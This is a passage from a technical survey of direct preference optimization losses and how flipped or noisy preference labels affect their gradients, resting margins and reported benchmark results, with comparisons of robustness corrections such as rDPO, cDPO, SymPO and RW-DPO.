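| Log-sigmoid with offset (SimPO) | −log σ(u − 1) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Bare sigmoid | σ(−u) | 0.018 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
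| KTO, desirable response | σ(−v) | 0.018 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.018 |

Comparisons along a row are more informative than comparisons down a column, because multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. At u = −4, a pair's weight is five times its starting value under the squared loss, about twice its starting value under the log-sigmoid loss, unchanged under the hinge loss, and 7% of its starting value under the bare sigmoid loss.

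The log-sigmoid and the bare sigmoid differ most on these badly misranked pairs. At u = −4, DPO's log-sigmoid loss gives the pair a weight of 0.98, the largest in the table, while the bare sigmoid loss gives it 0.018. At u = 4, both weights are about 0.018. In the earlier three-pair batch at β = 0.1, with margins of −2, 0 and 4, the misranked pair had 63% of the total weight under DPO. Under the bare sigmoid it has 28%, and the zero-margin pair has 67%.

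Which behaviour is better depends on why the pair is misranked. A small weight limits the damage if the label is wrong, but leaves the mistake uncorrected if the label is right and the pair is hard. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the margin alone. With a reference model, every pair's margin starts at 0, so it can reach −4 only if training on other pairs pushes it there. SimPO margins have no common starting point. At β = 10, a pair's margin starts at −4 if the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.4 below the rejected one's. With a plain sigmoid in place of SimPO's log-sigmoid, and no offset, that pair would have almost no weight from the first step.

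### What the comparisons found

In 2024, Tang and colleagues trained models with the log-sigmoid, squared and hinge losses, and with three others from classification research, namely the exponential loss exp(−u), a squared loss that is zero above its target, and the Savage loss σ(−u)². They list the Savage loss as convex, but it is convex only above u = −0.69. Its weight is 2σ(u)σ(−u)², which is only 0.035 at u = −4, so the comparison included a loss that nearly ignores badly misranked pairs.

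For the main experiment, they relabelled a summarisation dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which also judged the trained policies. They varied β and evaluated each run at intervals over 20,000 steps. As the policies drifted from the starting model, win rates rose and then fell. All six losses reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence, but with a β of about 1 for the two squared losses and about 10 for most of the others.

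The expansion at zero explains only part of that difference. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is 1 for both the squared and the exponential loss, yet at a large β the exponential loss allowed more drift than the squared loss, and about as much as the log-sigmoid. The weight's behaviour at larger margins must matter too, as Tang and colleagues argue, because the exponential loss keeps raising the margin, while the squared loss eventually stops. In a second experiment, with the dataset's original labels and the language model PaLM 2 as judge, the losses again performed similarly, and all did best with β between 0.1 and 1.

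These results are weak evidence about training on wrong labels. In the main experiment, the same model labelled the pairs and judged the outcome, so the evaluation would have missed its labelling mistakes. Neither experiment added label noise or compared the losses at different noise rates.

The source of the responses may matter more than the choice among these losses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) varied the source in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, working mainly with the IPO loss. On four datasets, training on fresh responses from the current policy generally gave better win rates than training on a fixed dataset at the same KL divergence.

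Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO with SLiC and other methods on Pythia and Llama models of 1.4B to 30B parameters. DPO matched or beat SLiC at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13B upwards. SLiC also differs from DPO in having an SFT term and no reference model, so its hinge loss may not be the cause of the gap. KTO matched or beat DPO in their tests from 1B to 30B, even when it was trained on the same pairs split into single responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no single loss is best in every setting.

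*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison, tuned each method more thoroughly, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight methods. On Reddit summaries with a 3B Llama model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons, IPO 91.4% and SimPO 91.6%. APO-Zero, which applies the bare sigmoid to single responses, did best at 92.6%.

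On UltraFeedback with an 8B Llama model, pairwise methods, which compare the two responses of a pair, had higher win rates than methods that score each response separately. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the pairwise methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, won between 19.0% and 21.5%, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the others. Pairwise methods also did better with Mistral 7B, where IPO led them on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO led them on ArenaHard. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate scoring wastes capacity on moving all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't change their ranking.

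One of the weaker methods in that group was Cal-DPO, which adds squared terms that pull each response's log-ratio towards a fixed target. After tuning, its win rate on ArenaHard with the 8B model was 15.2%, against 19.0% for DPO. The *Cal-DPO* paper (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) had reported large improvements over DPO.

The bell-shaped weight probably did not limit APO-Zero's performance on UltraFeedback. APO-Zero scored 17.3% on ArenaHard, the highest of the four methods that score responses separately, two of which use the log-sigmoid. But those methods also differ in other ways, and none of the eight methods applied the bare sigmoid to a pair's margin, which would have isolated the effect of removing the logarithm.

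## What do wrongly labelled pairs do to the objective?

When an annotator swaps the labels on a pair that the model ranks well, the log-sigmoid loss gives the pair close to the maximum weight, because it now appears badly misranked. One such pair has little effect, but averaging the loss over random flips shows the effect of many.

### The average loss under flips

In this section, u is the margin of the better response over the worse one, whatever the label says. If annotators reverse each label independently with probability ε, the average loss takes the same form as the loss averaged over disagreeing judges, with η = 1 − ε:

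(1 − ε)[−log σ(u)] + ε[−log σ(−u)].

Label smoothing leads to the same formula, because it trains on each clean label and its opposite with weights 1 − ε and ε. Training on flipped labels is therefore the same, on average, as training on clean labels with smoothing.

Since −log σ(−u) equals −log σ(u) + u, the average loss simplifies to −log σ(u) + εu. This is the clean loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. The pull towards a larger margin is now

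σ(−u) − ε = (1 − ε) − σ(u),

which is zero at u = log((1 − ε)/ε), the resting point. Training raises margins below that point and lowers margins above it. For ε = 0.1 the resting point is log 9, or about 2.2.

This is a loose limit on the policy. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 means a log-ratio gap of 22, so the policy's odds of writing the better response rather than the worse one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion since the start of training.

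The analysis so far treats flips as the only source of wrong labels, but *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also allows for the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model. If judges pick the better response with probability p before any flips, the best DPO policy under noise implies the probability p + (1 − 2p)ε. With ε = 0.1, a true reward difference of 1 shrinks to a margin of 0.78, a difference of 3 shrinks to 1.83, and the margin never exceeds 2.2, however large the difference. Flips compress large differences much more than small ones, but they don't reverse any as long as ε is below one half. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, DPO would still rank every pair correctly.

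### Flipped pairs gain weight as training succeeds

At u = 0 every pair has a weight of 0.5, so flipped pairs supply a fraction ε of the total. As u grows, a correctly labelled pair's weight σ(−u) falls and a flipped pair's weight σ(u) rises. The flipped pairs' share of the total is

εσ(u) / [(1 − ε)σ(−u) + εσ(u)].

| Flip rate ε | Share at u = 0 | Share at u = 1 | Share at u = 2 | Resting point |
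|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 13% | 28% | 2.94 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23% | 45% | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 65% | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 54% | 76% | 0.85 |

At the resting point the share is 50% for any flip rate, because the two groups pull equally hard in opposite directions.

Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's weighting may amplify noise. Flipped pairs do take a larger share of the total weight as u grows, but mostly because correct pairs lose weight. Between u = 0 and u = 2, a flipped pair's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88, a factor of about 1.8, while a correct pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12, a factor of about 4.

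*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias in the gradient as the expected gradient on noisy labels minus the expected gradient on clean labels. Each pair contributes its flip rate times the difference between its gradient with the label reversed and its gradient with the label intact. For the log-sigmoid loss, the weights σ(u) and σ(−u) add up to 1, so the contribution is β times the flip rate times ∇Δ. Apart from changes in ∇Δ, this contribution stays the same throughout training, while the clean gradient it opposes shrinks as the margin grows. With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, it cancels 20% of the clean gradient at u = 0, 37% at u = 1 and 84% at u = 2.

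The gradient also stays noisy at the resting point. With ε = 0.1, each correct pair pulls the margin up with strength 0.1 and each flipped pair pulls it down with strength 0.9. These pulls average to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If all pairs act on the same margin, the average pull in a batch of four has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the margin keeps fluctuating around the resting point, whereas on clean labels the pull would fade.

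### How margins grow over time

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, turn the pull into a prediction about the course of training. They imagine a policy that can write only two responses, and they let the training steps become infinitely small. The log-ratio gap Δ then grows at a rate given by the loss's weight. For DPO on clean labels, starting from u = 0, the solution is

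u + exp(u) = β²t + 1,

where t is training time in suitable units. The margin has no upper limit, but it grows only logarithmically. Reaching u = 2 takes 8.4 units of β²t, reaching u = 4 takes 58, and reaching u = 6 takes 408. Under IPO's squared loss, Δ instead approaches 1/(2τ) exponentially, where τ is IPO's regularisation strength.

Flips give DPO the finite resting point derived above, a change that Xu and colleagues call a phase transition. IPO has one even without flips, and flips move it from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ) without changing how fast training approaches it. In a DPO run of ordinary length, though, a very low flip rate would look the same as no flips. With ε = 0.001 the resting point is u = 6.9, and even clean training would take about a hundred times as long to reach that point as to reach u = 2.2.

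To test the prediction, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with β = 0.1. They updated only low-rank adapters, a small set of added parameters. The measured log-ratio gaps fell as the flip rate rose, but they were several times larger than the formula predicts. The researchers therefore fitted a scale factor of 4.4 to the clean run and applied it to the noisy ones.

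| Flip rate ε | Resting Δ by formula | Formula × 4.4 | Measured final Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1041 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 61 | 64 |

With only one adjustable number, the scaled formula fits well, but it does less well in a comparison that needs no scale factor. The gap at ε = 0.05 should be 2.1 times the gap at ε = 0.2, but it was 1.8 times. The factor also has no firm explanation. A change in training speed alone cannot explain it, because that would not move the resting point. Xu and colleagues attribute the shift to interactions between pairs, which their two-response model leaves out, and say nobody can yet predict the factor.

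The drop in DPO's final gap is hard to put down to chance, because it appeared on other data too. With 10% flips, the gap fell from 465 to 44 on the full MATH training set, from 257 to 41 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 160 to 46 on the programming tasks of MBPP. Runs do vary widely, though. Four clean DPO runs with different seeds ended at 785, 2219, 152 and 348, and the lowest isn't far above the 114 measured with 5% flips. The predicted shift in IPO, from 5 to 4, is too small to see in these experiments, where IPO's noisy runs ended at 1.4, 7.1 and 0.3 on the same three datasets.

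### One shared margin or many

The averaged loss applies to a model that gives correct and flipped pairs the same margin. But most real pairs have only one label, and a large model may be able to learn each label separately. If it can, the loss has no minimum at a finite margin. Smoothing, by contrast, puts both labels on every pair, so each pair's loss has a minimum at a finite margin even if the model memorises the pair.

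Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive the push that one pair gives another when the responses are single words. It depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are, and on whether the chosen and rejected words match. A simplified case shows what this does to flipped pairs. Suppose that every ∇Δ, taken from the worse response to the better one, has length 1, and that any two of them have the dot product c. Let v be a flipped pair's margin in the direction of its wrong label. In a step over all N pairs, v changes in proportion to

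(1 − c)σ(−v)/N − c[(1 − ε)σ(−u) − εσ(−v)].

The expression in brackets is the pull that all pairs share, and the term before it comes from the pair's own label. If c = 1, only the shared pull remains and the averaged loss is exact. If c = 0, the model learns each pair separately. Flipped labels then don't harm other pairs, but nothing the model learns carries over to new ones.

For values in between, the own-label term is tiny at first because it is divided by N, and the flipped pairs move in the correct direction with the other pairs. Near the resting point the shared pull vanishes, but σ(−v) is still about 0.9 for ε = 0.1. Over many passes through the data, the model then learns the wrong labels one by one. As it does, the flipped pairs lose weight, the shared pull turns positive again, and the margins of correct pairs grow past the resting point. Averaging therefore describes a short run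 reasonably well but a long run poorly.

Experiments with DPO suggest that learning individual labels takes a long time. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked individual training pairs in GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Before the models began to overfit, DPO rarely changed which response in a pair the model ranked higher, and mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting began. These results are indirect evidence about memorised flips, because a pair's DPO margin can turn positive while the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability.

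Memorisation could explain part of the scale factor in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. If each of the 500 problems supplied one pair, 1,000 steps with a batch of four make eight passes through the data, enough for the model to start learning individual labels. The run on the full MATH set made only about one pass, and its margin with 10% flips was twice the formula's value instead of 4.4 times. But the MBPP run made about eleven passes and its margin was also roughly twice the formula's value, so the number of passes can't be the whole explanation.

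Xu and colleagues also ran a test that rules out memorisation, adding label smoothing to SimPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The final margins fell steadily as smoothing increased, from 1605 at ε = 0.01 to 341 at ε = 0.2, but the formula predicts 46 and 14. Xu and colleagues say the measured margins are 25 to 35 times the predicted ones, though their individual figures give ratios from 21 to 36.

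Units may explain much of this. SimPO's loss uses log-probabilities averaged over tokens, and a difference of several hundred per token is hardly believable, so the reported margins may be sums over whole responses. Whatever the units, a final value of 1605 doesn't show that the margin had stopped growing. The margin in the run without smoothing, which should have no limit, is described only as passing 500 and still rising. Preference accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% across smoothing rates.

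### How many flips can a correct ranking survive?

A compressed margin still ranks a pair correctly if it has the correct sign. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how often the margin has the correct sign on new pairs after a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their analysis covers DPO, IPO and SLiC together.

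One analysis covers all three losses at the start of training, when u = 0, because each loss gives correct and flipped pairs equal weight. The average gradient is then the clean-data gradient multiplied by 1 − 2ε. It is 80% as strong with 10% of pairs flipped, and 20% as strong with 40% flipped. The random variation between pairs doesn't shrink with it, so the model needs more data to find the right direction.

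Im and Li prove a precise version of this for prompts that call for one of two opposite answers. They model the prompts' internal representations as two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate ε comes within a certain distance of one half. That distance shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of training pairs. For looser clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, 30% flips require about 6 times as much data as clean labels, and 40% require 25 times as much.

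They tested this by asking a model whether it would make statements that express a particular attitude or its opposite. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs at flip rates from 0 to 50%. The two kinds of statement were farther apart in the model's representations for a willingness to make acausal trades than for a desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy held up to a higher flip rate. All three losses followed this pattern. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely and was more robust, while a 3B model separated them less and was the least robust.

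These conditions are favourable because the answers are short, the rule is the same for every statement, and the test measures only which answer ranks higher. Wrong labels seem to do more harm in open-ended writing. Luo and colleagues report that the quality of a DPO-trained language model fell steadily as they flipped a larger share of its labels.

### How common are wrong labels?

Papers on noisy preferences often quote high error rates. Im and Li put the noise in HH-RLHF at about 25–30%, and Liang and colleagues give a range of 20–40% across datasets labelled by people and by language models. Both papers take these figures from earlier work. The meaning of such a figure depends on how one decides that a label is wrong, and most preferences have no reference answer to check the label against.

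*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the preference data behind a family of reward models, measures label agreement directly. Its annotators relabelled a set of human-verified pairs in several ways and compared the new labels with the originals. When people guided a language model's annotations, agreement was 87% on objective tasks and 77% on subjective ones. Adding similar, already verified examples raised agreement to 93% and 84%.

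The error rate implied by 77% agreement depends on the errors in the verified labels. If the verified labels are perfect, 23% of the new labels are wrong and the resting point is 1.2. If both sets are equally noisy and err independently, about 13% of the labels in each are wrong and the resting point is 1.9. If both sets make the same mistakes, the error rate could be higher than the disagreement suggests.

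Shared mistakes are also a problem for the averaged loss, which assumes that flips are random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is hard to reconcile with random flips that cancel out, although the figure isn't an error rate for preference pairs, because the removed annotators may sometimes have been right.

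Im and Li expect their guarantee to carry over to pairs with different flip rates, with ε as the average rate. That is plausible when the flips are scattered across the data. But suppose annotators get 60% of the labels wrong on one sixth of the prompts and none wrong on the rest. The average flip rate is 10%, yet the resting point on that sixth is log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. If the model can tell those prompts apart, the loss trains it to prefer the worse response on them, and collecting more labels from the same annotators only makes it more certain to learn that preference.

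## Which changes to the loss undo the effect of wrong labels?

Flipping labels at random with probability ε adds εu to the expected log-sigmoid loss, where u is the margin of the better response. A correction can cancel this term, replace the loss with one that doesn't produce it, or try to find the flipped pairs and treat them differently. All three approaches change the weight σ(−u). From here on, u is again the margin of the response recorded as chosen, so a flipped pair has a negative margin when the model ranks its responses correctly.

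### cDPO subtracts a constant and rDPO adds one

Conservative DPO (cDPO) is DPO with label smoothing at rate ε. Its weight is

(1 − ε)σ(−u) − εσ(u) = (1 − ε) − σ(u) = σ(−u) − ε.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit cDPO to a 2023 note by Mitchell. Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the loss on the opposite label instead of adding it:

{(1 − ε)[−log σ(u)] − ε[−log σ(−u)]} / (1 − 2ε).

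Its weight is

[(1 − ε)σ(−u) + εσ(u)] / (1 − 2ε) = σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1, cDPO therefore subtracts 0.1 from every pair's DPO weight, and rDPO adds 0.125. For a pair at u = 4, where the DPO weight is 0.018, cDPO gives a weight of −0.08, which lowers the margin, and rDPO gives +0.14, which keeps raising it.

The rDPO loss is −log σ(m) − cm, where m is the margin under the given label and c = ε/(1 − 2ε). If a pair's margin under the correct label is u, the extra term −cm equals −cu when the given label is correct and +cu when it is flipped. Its average is therefore −c(1 − 2ε)u, or −εu. This cancels the εu that flips add to the average of −log σ(m), so the expected loss equals the clean loss and rDPO is unbiased.

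cDPO moves the expected loss the other way. Flips already smooth the labels on average, and cDPO smooths them again. With both rates at 0.1, the wrong response receives a share of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the resting point drops from 2.2 to 1.5. What cDPO does offer is the finite limit that smoothing puts on every pair's margin.

rDPO has no such limit. As u grows, its loss falls towards minus infinity, and a pair's weight never drops below c. Among many similar pairs, the flipped ones hold the others back. But a model that can fit each pair separately will keep widening every margin until training stops, including the margins of flipped pairs. Each flipped pair also does more harm than under DPO. At u = −4 its weight is 1.11, compared with 0.98.

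The correction also increases the variance that label flips add to the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the rDPO loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε has variance ε(1 − ε)u², which is bounded if the model's outputs are. The DPO loss has the same variance under the same flips, but multiplying the rDPO loss by 1 − 2ε also shrinks its signal. On the original scale, rDPO's variance is 1/(1 − 2ε)² times DPO's, or 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from normalisation, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping the bound the same as with no flipped labels therefore requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, the same factor that Im and Li found for loosely clustered prompts.

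A developer who knows ε can also use the exact likelihood of the recorded label and minimise

−log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)].

cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this one. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the exact likelihood is biased too, because its expected value differs from the clean loss. Its minimum is nevertheless in the right place, given enough data, because the predicted rate of recorded labels matches the real one only when σ(u) is the true preference probability. Its weight differs sharply from the other two for pairs that the model contradicts:

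| Loss, with ε = 0.1 | u = −4 | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

If one label in ten is wrong, a label to which the model assigns a very low probability is probably a mistake, so the exact likelihood gives it less weight.

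### Losses that flips only rescale

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) = K for every u, where K is a constant. The bare sigmoid loss σ(−u) meets this condition with K = 1. For a pair with margin u under its correct label, the expected loss under flips is

(1 − ε)ℓ(u) + εℓ(−u) = (1 − ε)ℓ(u) + ε[K − ℓ(u)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(u) + εK.

If every pair has the same flip rate ε, and ε is below one half, flips multiply the average symmetric loss by a positive number and add a constant, so its minimiser doesn't change. The developer doesn't need to know ε. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this result from classification to preference optimisation in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, and call the method SymPO.

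The same result follows from the weights. Differentiating the symmetry condition gives ℓ′(u) = ℓ′(−u), so a pair has the same weight at u and at −u. For the same two responses, a correct label and a flipped label therefore give gradients of equal size in opposite directions. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the average gradient is 1 − 2ε times the gradient with correct labels.

This equality also has a drawback, because a symmetric loss must give a badly misranked pair the same weight as a pair ranked correctly by the same margin. A linear loss keeps that weight constant however large the margin gets. The bare sigmoid makes it small, so a correctly labelled pair that the model badly misranks gets almost no gradient. In the two-response model of Xu and colleagues, raising a correctly labelled pair from u = −4 to 0 takes 5 units of β²t with the log-sigmoid and 63 with the bare sigmoid.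 Doubling the bare sigmoid loss, so that both losses give the same weight at u = 0, still leaves it about six times slower.

Symmetric losses can keep the same minimiser when some labels are wrong, but Olmin and Lindsten (2022) prove in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that these losses don't in general recover the true label probabilities. If 51% of judges prefer one response, the bare sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin, just as it is when 99% do. The log-sigmoid loss also preserves the ranking when the model is flexible and data are plentiful, so the symmetric loss helps most clearly when the model is too limited to fit every pair. The εu term in the log-sigmoid loss can then change how the model trades one pair off against another, whereas rescaling the whole loss cannot. Olmin and Lindsten also found that, with finite data, models trained with robust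 losses still overfitted to noisy labels.

The theorem also needs the flip rate to be the same for every pair. If it varies, so does the factor 1 − 2ε, and the minimiser can move unless the model can bring the clean loss to zero. Nishimori and colleagues argue that it is harmless for the flip rate to depend on whether the better response is listed first or second. Swapping the two responses also swaps the label, so the two error rates can be replaced by their average. Using the average is exact only if the listing order carries no information about the pair. Their example is an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 regardless of quality. This annotator errs only on pairs where GPT-3.5 wrote the better response, and a language model may recognise those pairs by their style.

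### ROPO keeps some weight on contradicted pairs

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, is a compromise between the log-sigmoid and the bare sigmoid. Its weight is

[4α/(1 + α)²] · σ(−u)[1 + ασ(u)], with α ≥ 1.

This weight is the DPO weight plus α times the bare sigmoid's weight, scaled to a maximum of 1. With α = 4, it peaks at u = −0.5. As u falls further, the weight drops to 0.67 at u = −4 and levels off at 0.64, so hard pairs keep a usable gradient. Flipped labels still shift the minimum because part of the loss is still the log-sigmoid, but they shift it less than under DPO.

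ROPO also filters the data by alternating between training and dropping a fixed share of pairs, those with the highest loss. It samples new responses to replace what it drops. Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss is a poor guide to which pairs to drop. For example, if 30% of labels are flipped and the true preferences are 60 to 40, the model's implied probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimum to guarantee that a correct pair has a lower loss than a flipped one.

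When Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, the win rate fell by at most 4% for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. That result reflects the combined effect of the loss, the filter and the new responses, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the weighting alone.

### Distributionally robust losses

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the data. Applied literally to preference data, it gives extra weight to the pairs with the highest loss, which is counterproductive if many of them have wrong labels. Dr. DPO uses similar mathematics with the opposite sign, weighting the pairs in a batch in proportion to exp(−loss/b), where b is a tuning constant. For the log-sigmoid loss, this factor is σ(u)^(1/b). At b = 1, a pair's gradient weight is σ(u)σ(−u) divided by the batch average of σ(u), so it follows the same bell-shaped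 curve as the gradient weight of the bare sigmoid loss.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) assumes the worst case only for the labels. Its method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label q, the estimated probability that the first response is better. It then computes the loss under the worst shift in q of up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where the constant ρ controls the maximum size of the shift. The worst shift is always towards the response that the model ranks lower, because that raises the loss.

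At ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.95, the adversary lowers the label to 0.88 once the model prefers the first response, and the resting margin drops from 2.9 to 2.0. For q between about 0.35 and 0.65, the adversary can move the label to either side of one half. The loss then pushes the margin back to zero whichever response the model starts to prefer, so DPO-PRO in effect treats these pairs as ties. If q is 0 or 1, however, the adversary cannot shift the label, and the method reduces to plain DPO. It therefore gives no protection against a wrong label on a pair with a single vote, unless the developer smooths that label first.

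Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with a Phi-3-mini model. They took soft labels from a reward model and mixed them with their opposites at rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The table gives win rates in percent against the dataset's chosen responses, with the reward model as judge.

| Method | No noise | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
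| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

On the reward-model metrics, DPO-PRO trails both baselines at a noise level of 0.3, although Kim and colleagues write that it beats them at every level. Its clearest lead is at 0.6, where more than half the labels mark the worse response as better, so a method can do well simply by learning less from them. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, Dr. DPO led at 0 and 0.3, and DPO-PRO led only at 0.6.

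In a second task, the model wrote reward functions for a public health programme. Without noise, DPO won 55% of comparisons, well ahead of the robust methods, Dr. DPO (40%) and DPO-PRO (35%). At a noise rate of 0.3, the order reversed, with DPO winning 45%, Dr. DPO 55% and DPO-PRO 64%. Both robust methods scored much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. No theory of label noise predicts this, so chance probably plays a large part in these figures.

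### Estimating a reliability for each pair

In RW-DPO (October 2026), Luo and colleagues give every pair its own reliability w, the probability that the annotation reports the true preference instead of its opposite. The recorded label then has probability wσ(u) + (1 − w)σ(−u), and the gradient weight is

(2w − 1)σ(u)σ(−u) / [wσ(u) + (1 − w)σ(−u)].

At w = 1, the gradient weight is σ(−u), as in DPO. At w = ½ it is zero, and at w = 0 it is −σ(u), which trains on the opposite label. Setting w = 1 − ε for every pair gives the exact likelihood of the noisy labels.

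RW-DPO adds a penalty for every w below 1, because with a free w for each pair, training could discount any label that conflicted with the model's margin. Training begins with plain DPO. The algorithm then divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' spread. If the result is above a negative cut-off, w stays at 1. If it is below, a formula sets w. Another round of DPO follows, using these weights. The language-model runs used a cut-off of −0.85. A pair with a scaled margin of −2 then gets w = 0.66 in the first round, which reduces its gradient weight near u = 0 from 0.50 to 0.16. The penalty stops growing at very low w, so the method can in principle reverse a label completely, but in these runs w stayed above one half.

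PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, mixes three losses for each pair: one for the recorded label, one for its opposite, and one for a tie, which pulls the margin towards zero. The mixture depends on how many standard deviations the pair's margin is from the running average. PLC-DPO can therefore treat a pair's label as flipped even when its margin is positive, if most other margins are larger. Training begins with plain DPO because early margins are a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

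Another approach learns the weighting rule itself. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* starts from the fact that giving weight g₁ to labels that favor the first response and g₂ to labels that favor the second shifts the best margin by log(g₁/g₂). The right ratio cancels the effect of flips exactly. If the true preference is 90% and 10% of labels are flipped, the recorded preference is 82%, and labels that favor the better response must count about twice as much as the others. But finding that ratio requires knowing the true preference, which training is supposed to discover.

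Earlier meta-learning methods usually tune the weighting rule on a small, trusted set of labels. The metadata-free version translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then tunes the rule so that the trained model ranks the two responses the same way for both wordings. Its reported gains on summarisation and dialogue are larger at medium and high flip rates than at low ones. The consistency test can miss errors, because a model that has learned a wrong preference may apply it to both wordings.

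### How the corrections compare

Luo and colleagues measured the error in the fitted parameters in simulations with a linear reward model. Averaged over flip rates of 10% to 40%, the relative error was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO, 0.39 for the exact noisy likelihood and 0.38 for RW-DPO. Nearly all of that improvement is in the size of the margins. The angle between the fitted and true parameters, which determines how the model ranks pairs, was 0.383 for DPO and rDPO and 0.378 for RW-DPO. On clean labels, the error was 0.16 for DPO, 0.18 for RW-DPO, 0.31 for the exact likelihood and 0.45 for rDPO, so assuming noise that isn't there can increase the error substantially. Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data, which is often unavailable in real projects.

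They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs and flipped up to 30% of the labels. A Skywork reward model compared the trained models with one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means equally good. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
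| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

cDPO did worse than making no correction at all, as double smoothing would suggest. At 30% flips it brings the resting margin down from 0.85 to 0.32. Some of the differences may be an effect of step size, since at u = 0 each loss weights all pairs equally and the three differ only in scale. With ε = 0.3 the starting weights are 0.2 for cDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 1.25 for rDPO. An optimiser such as Adam would remove most of that difference.

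The flat rows for PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are impressive, but much of the gain must come from something other than detecting wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, and the share of that weight on flipped pairs was no higher than it would be by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, while their accuracy at ranking clean pairs fell slightly.

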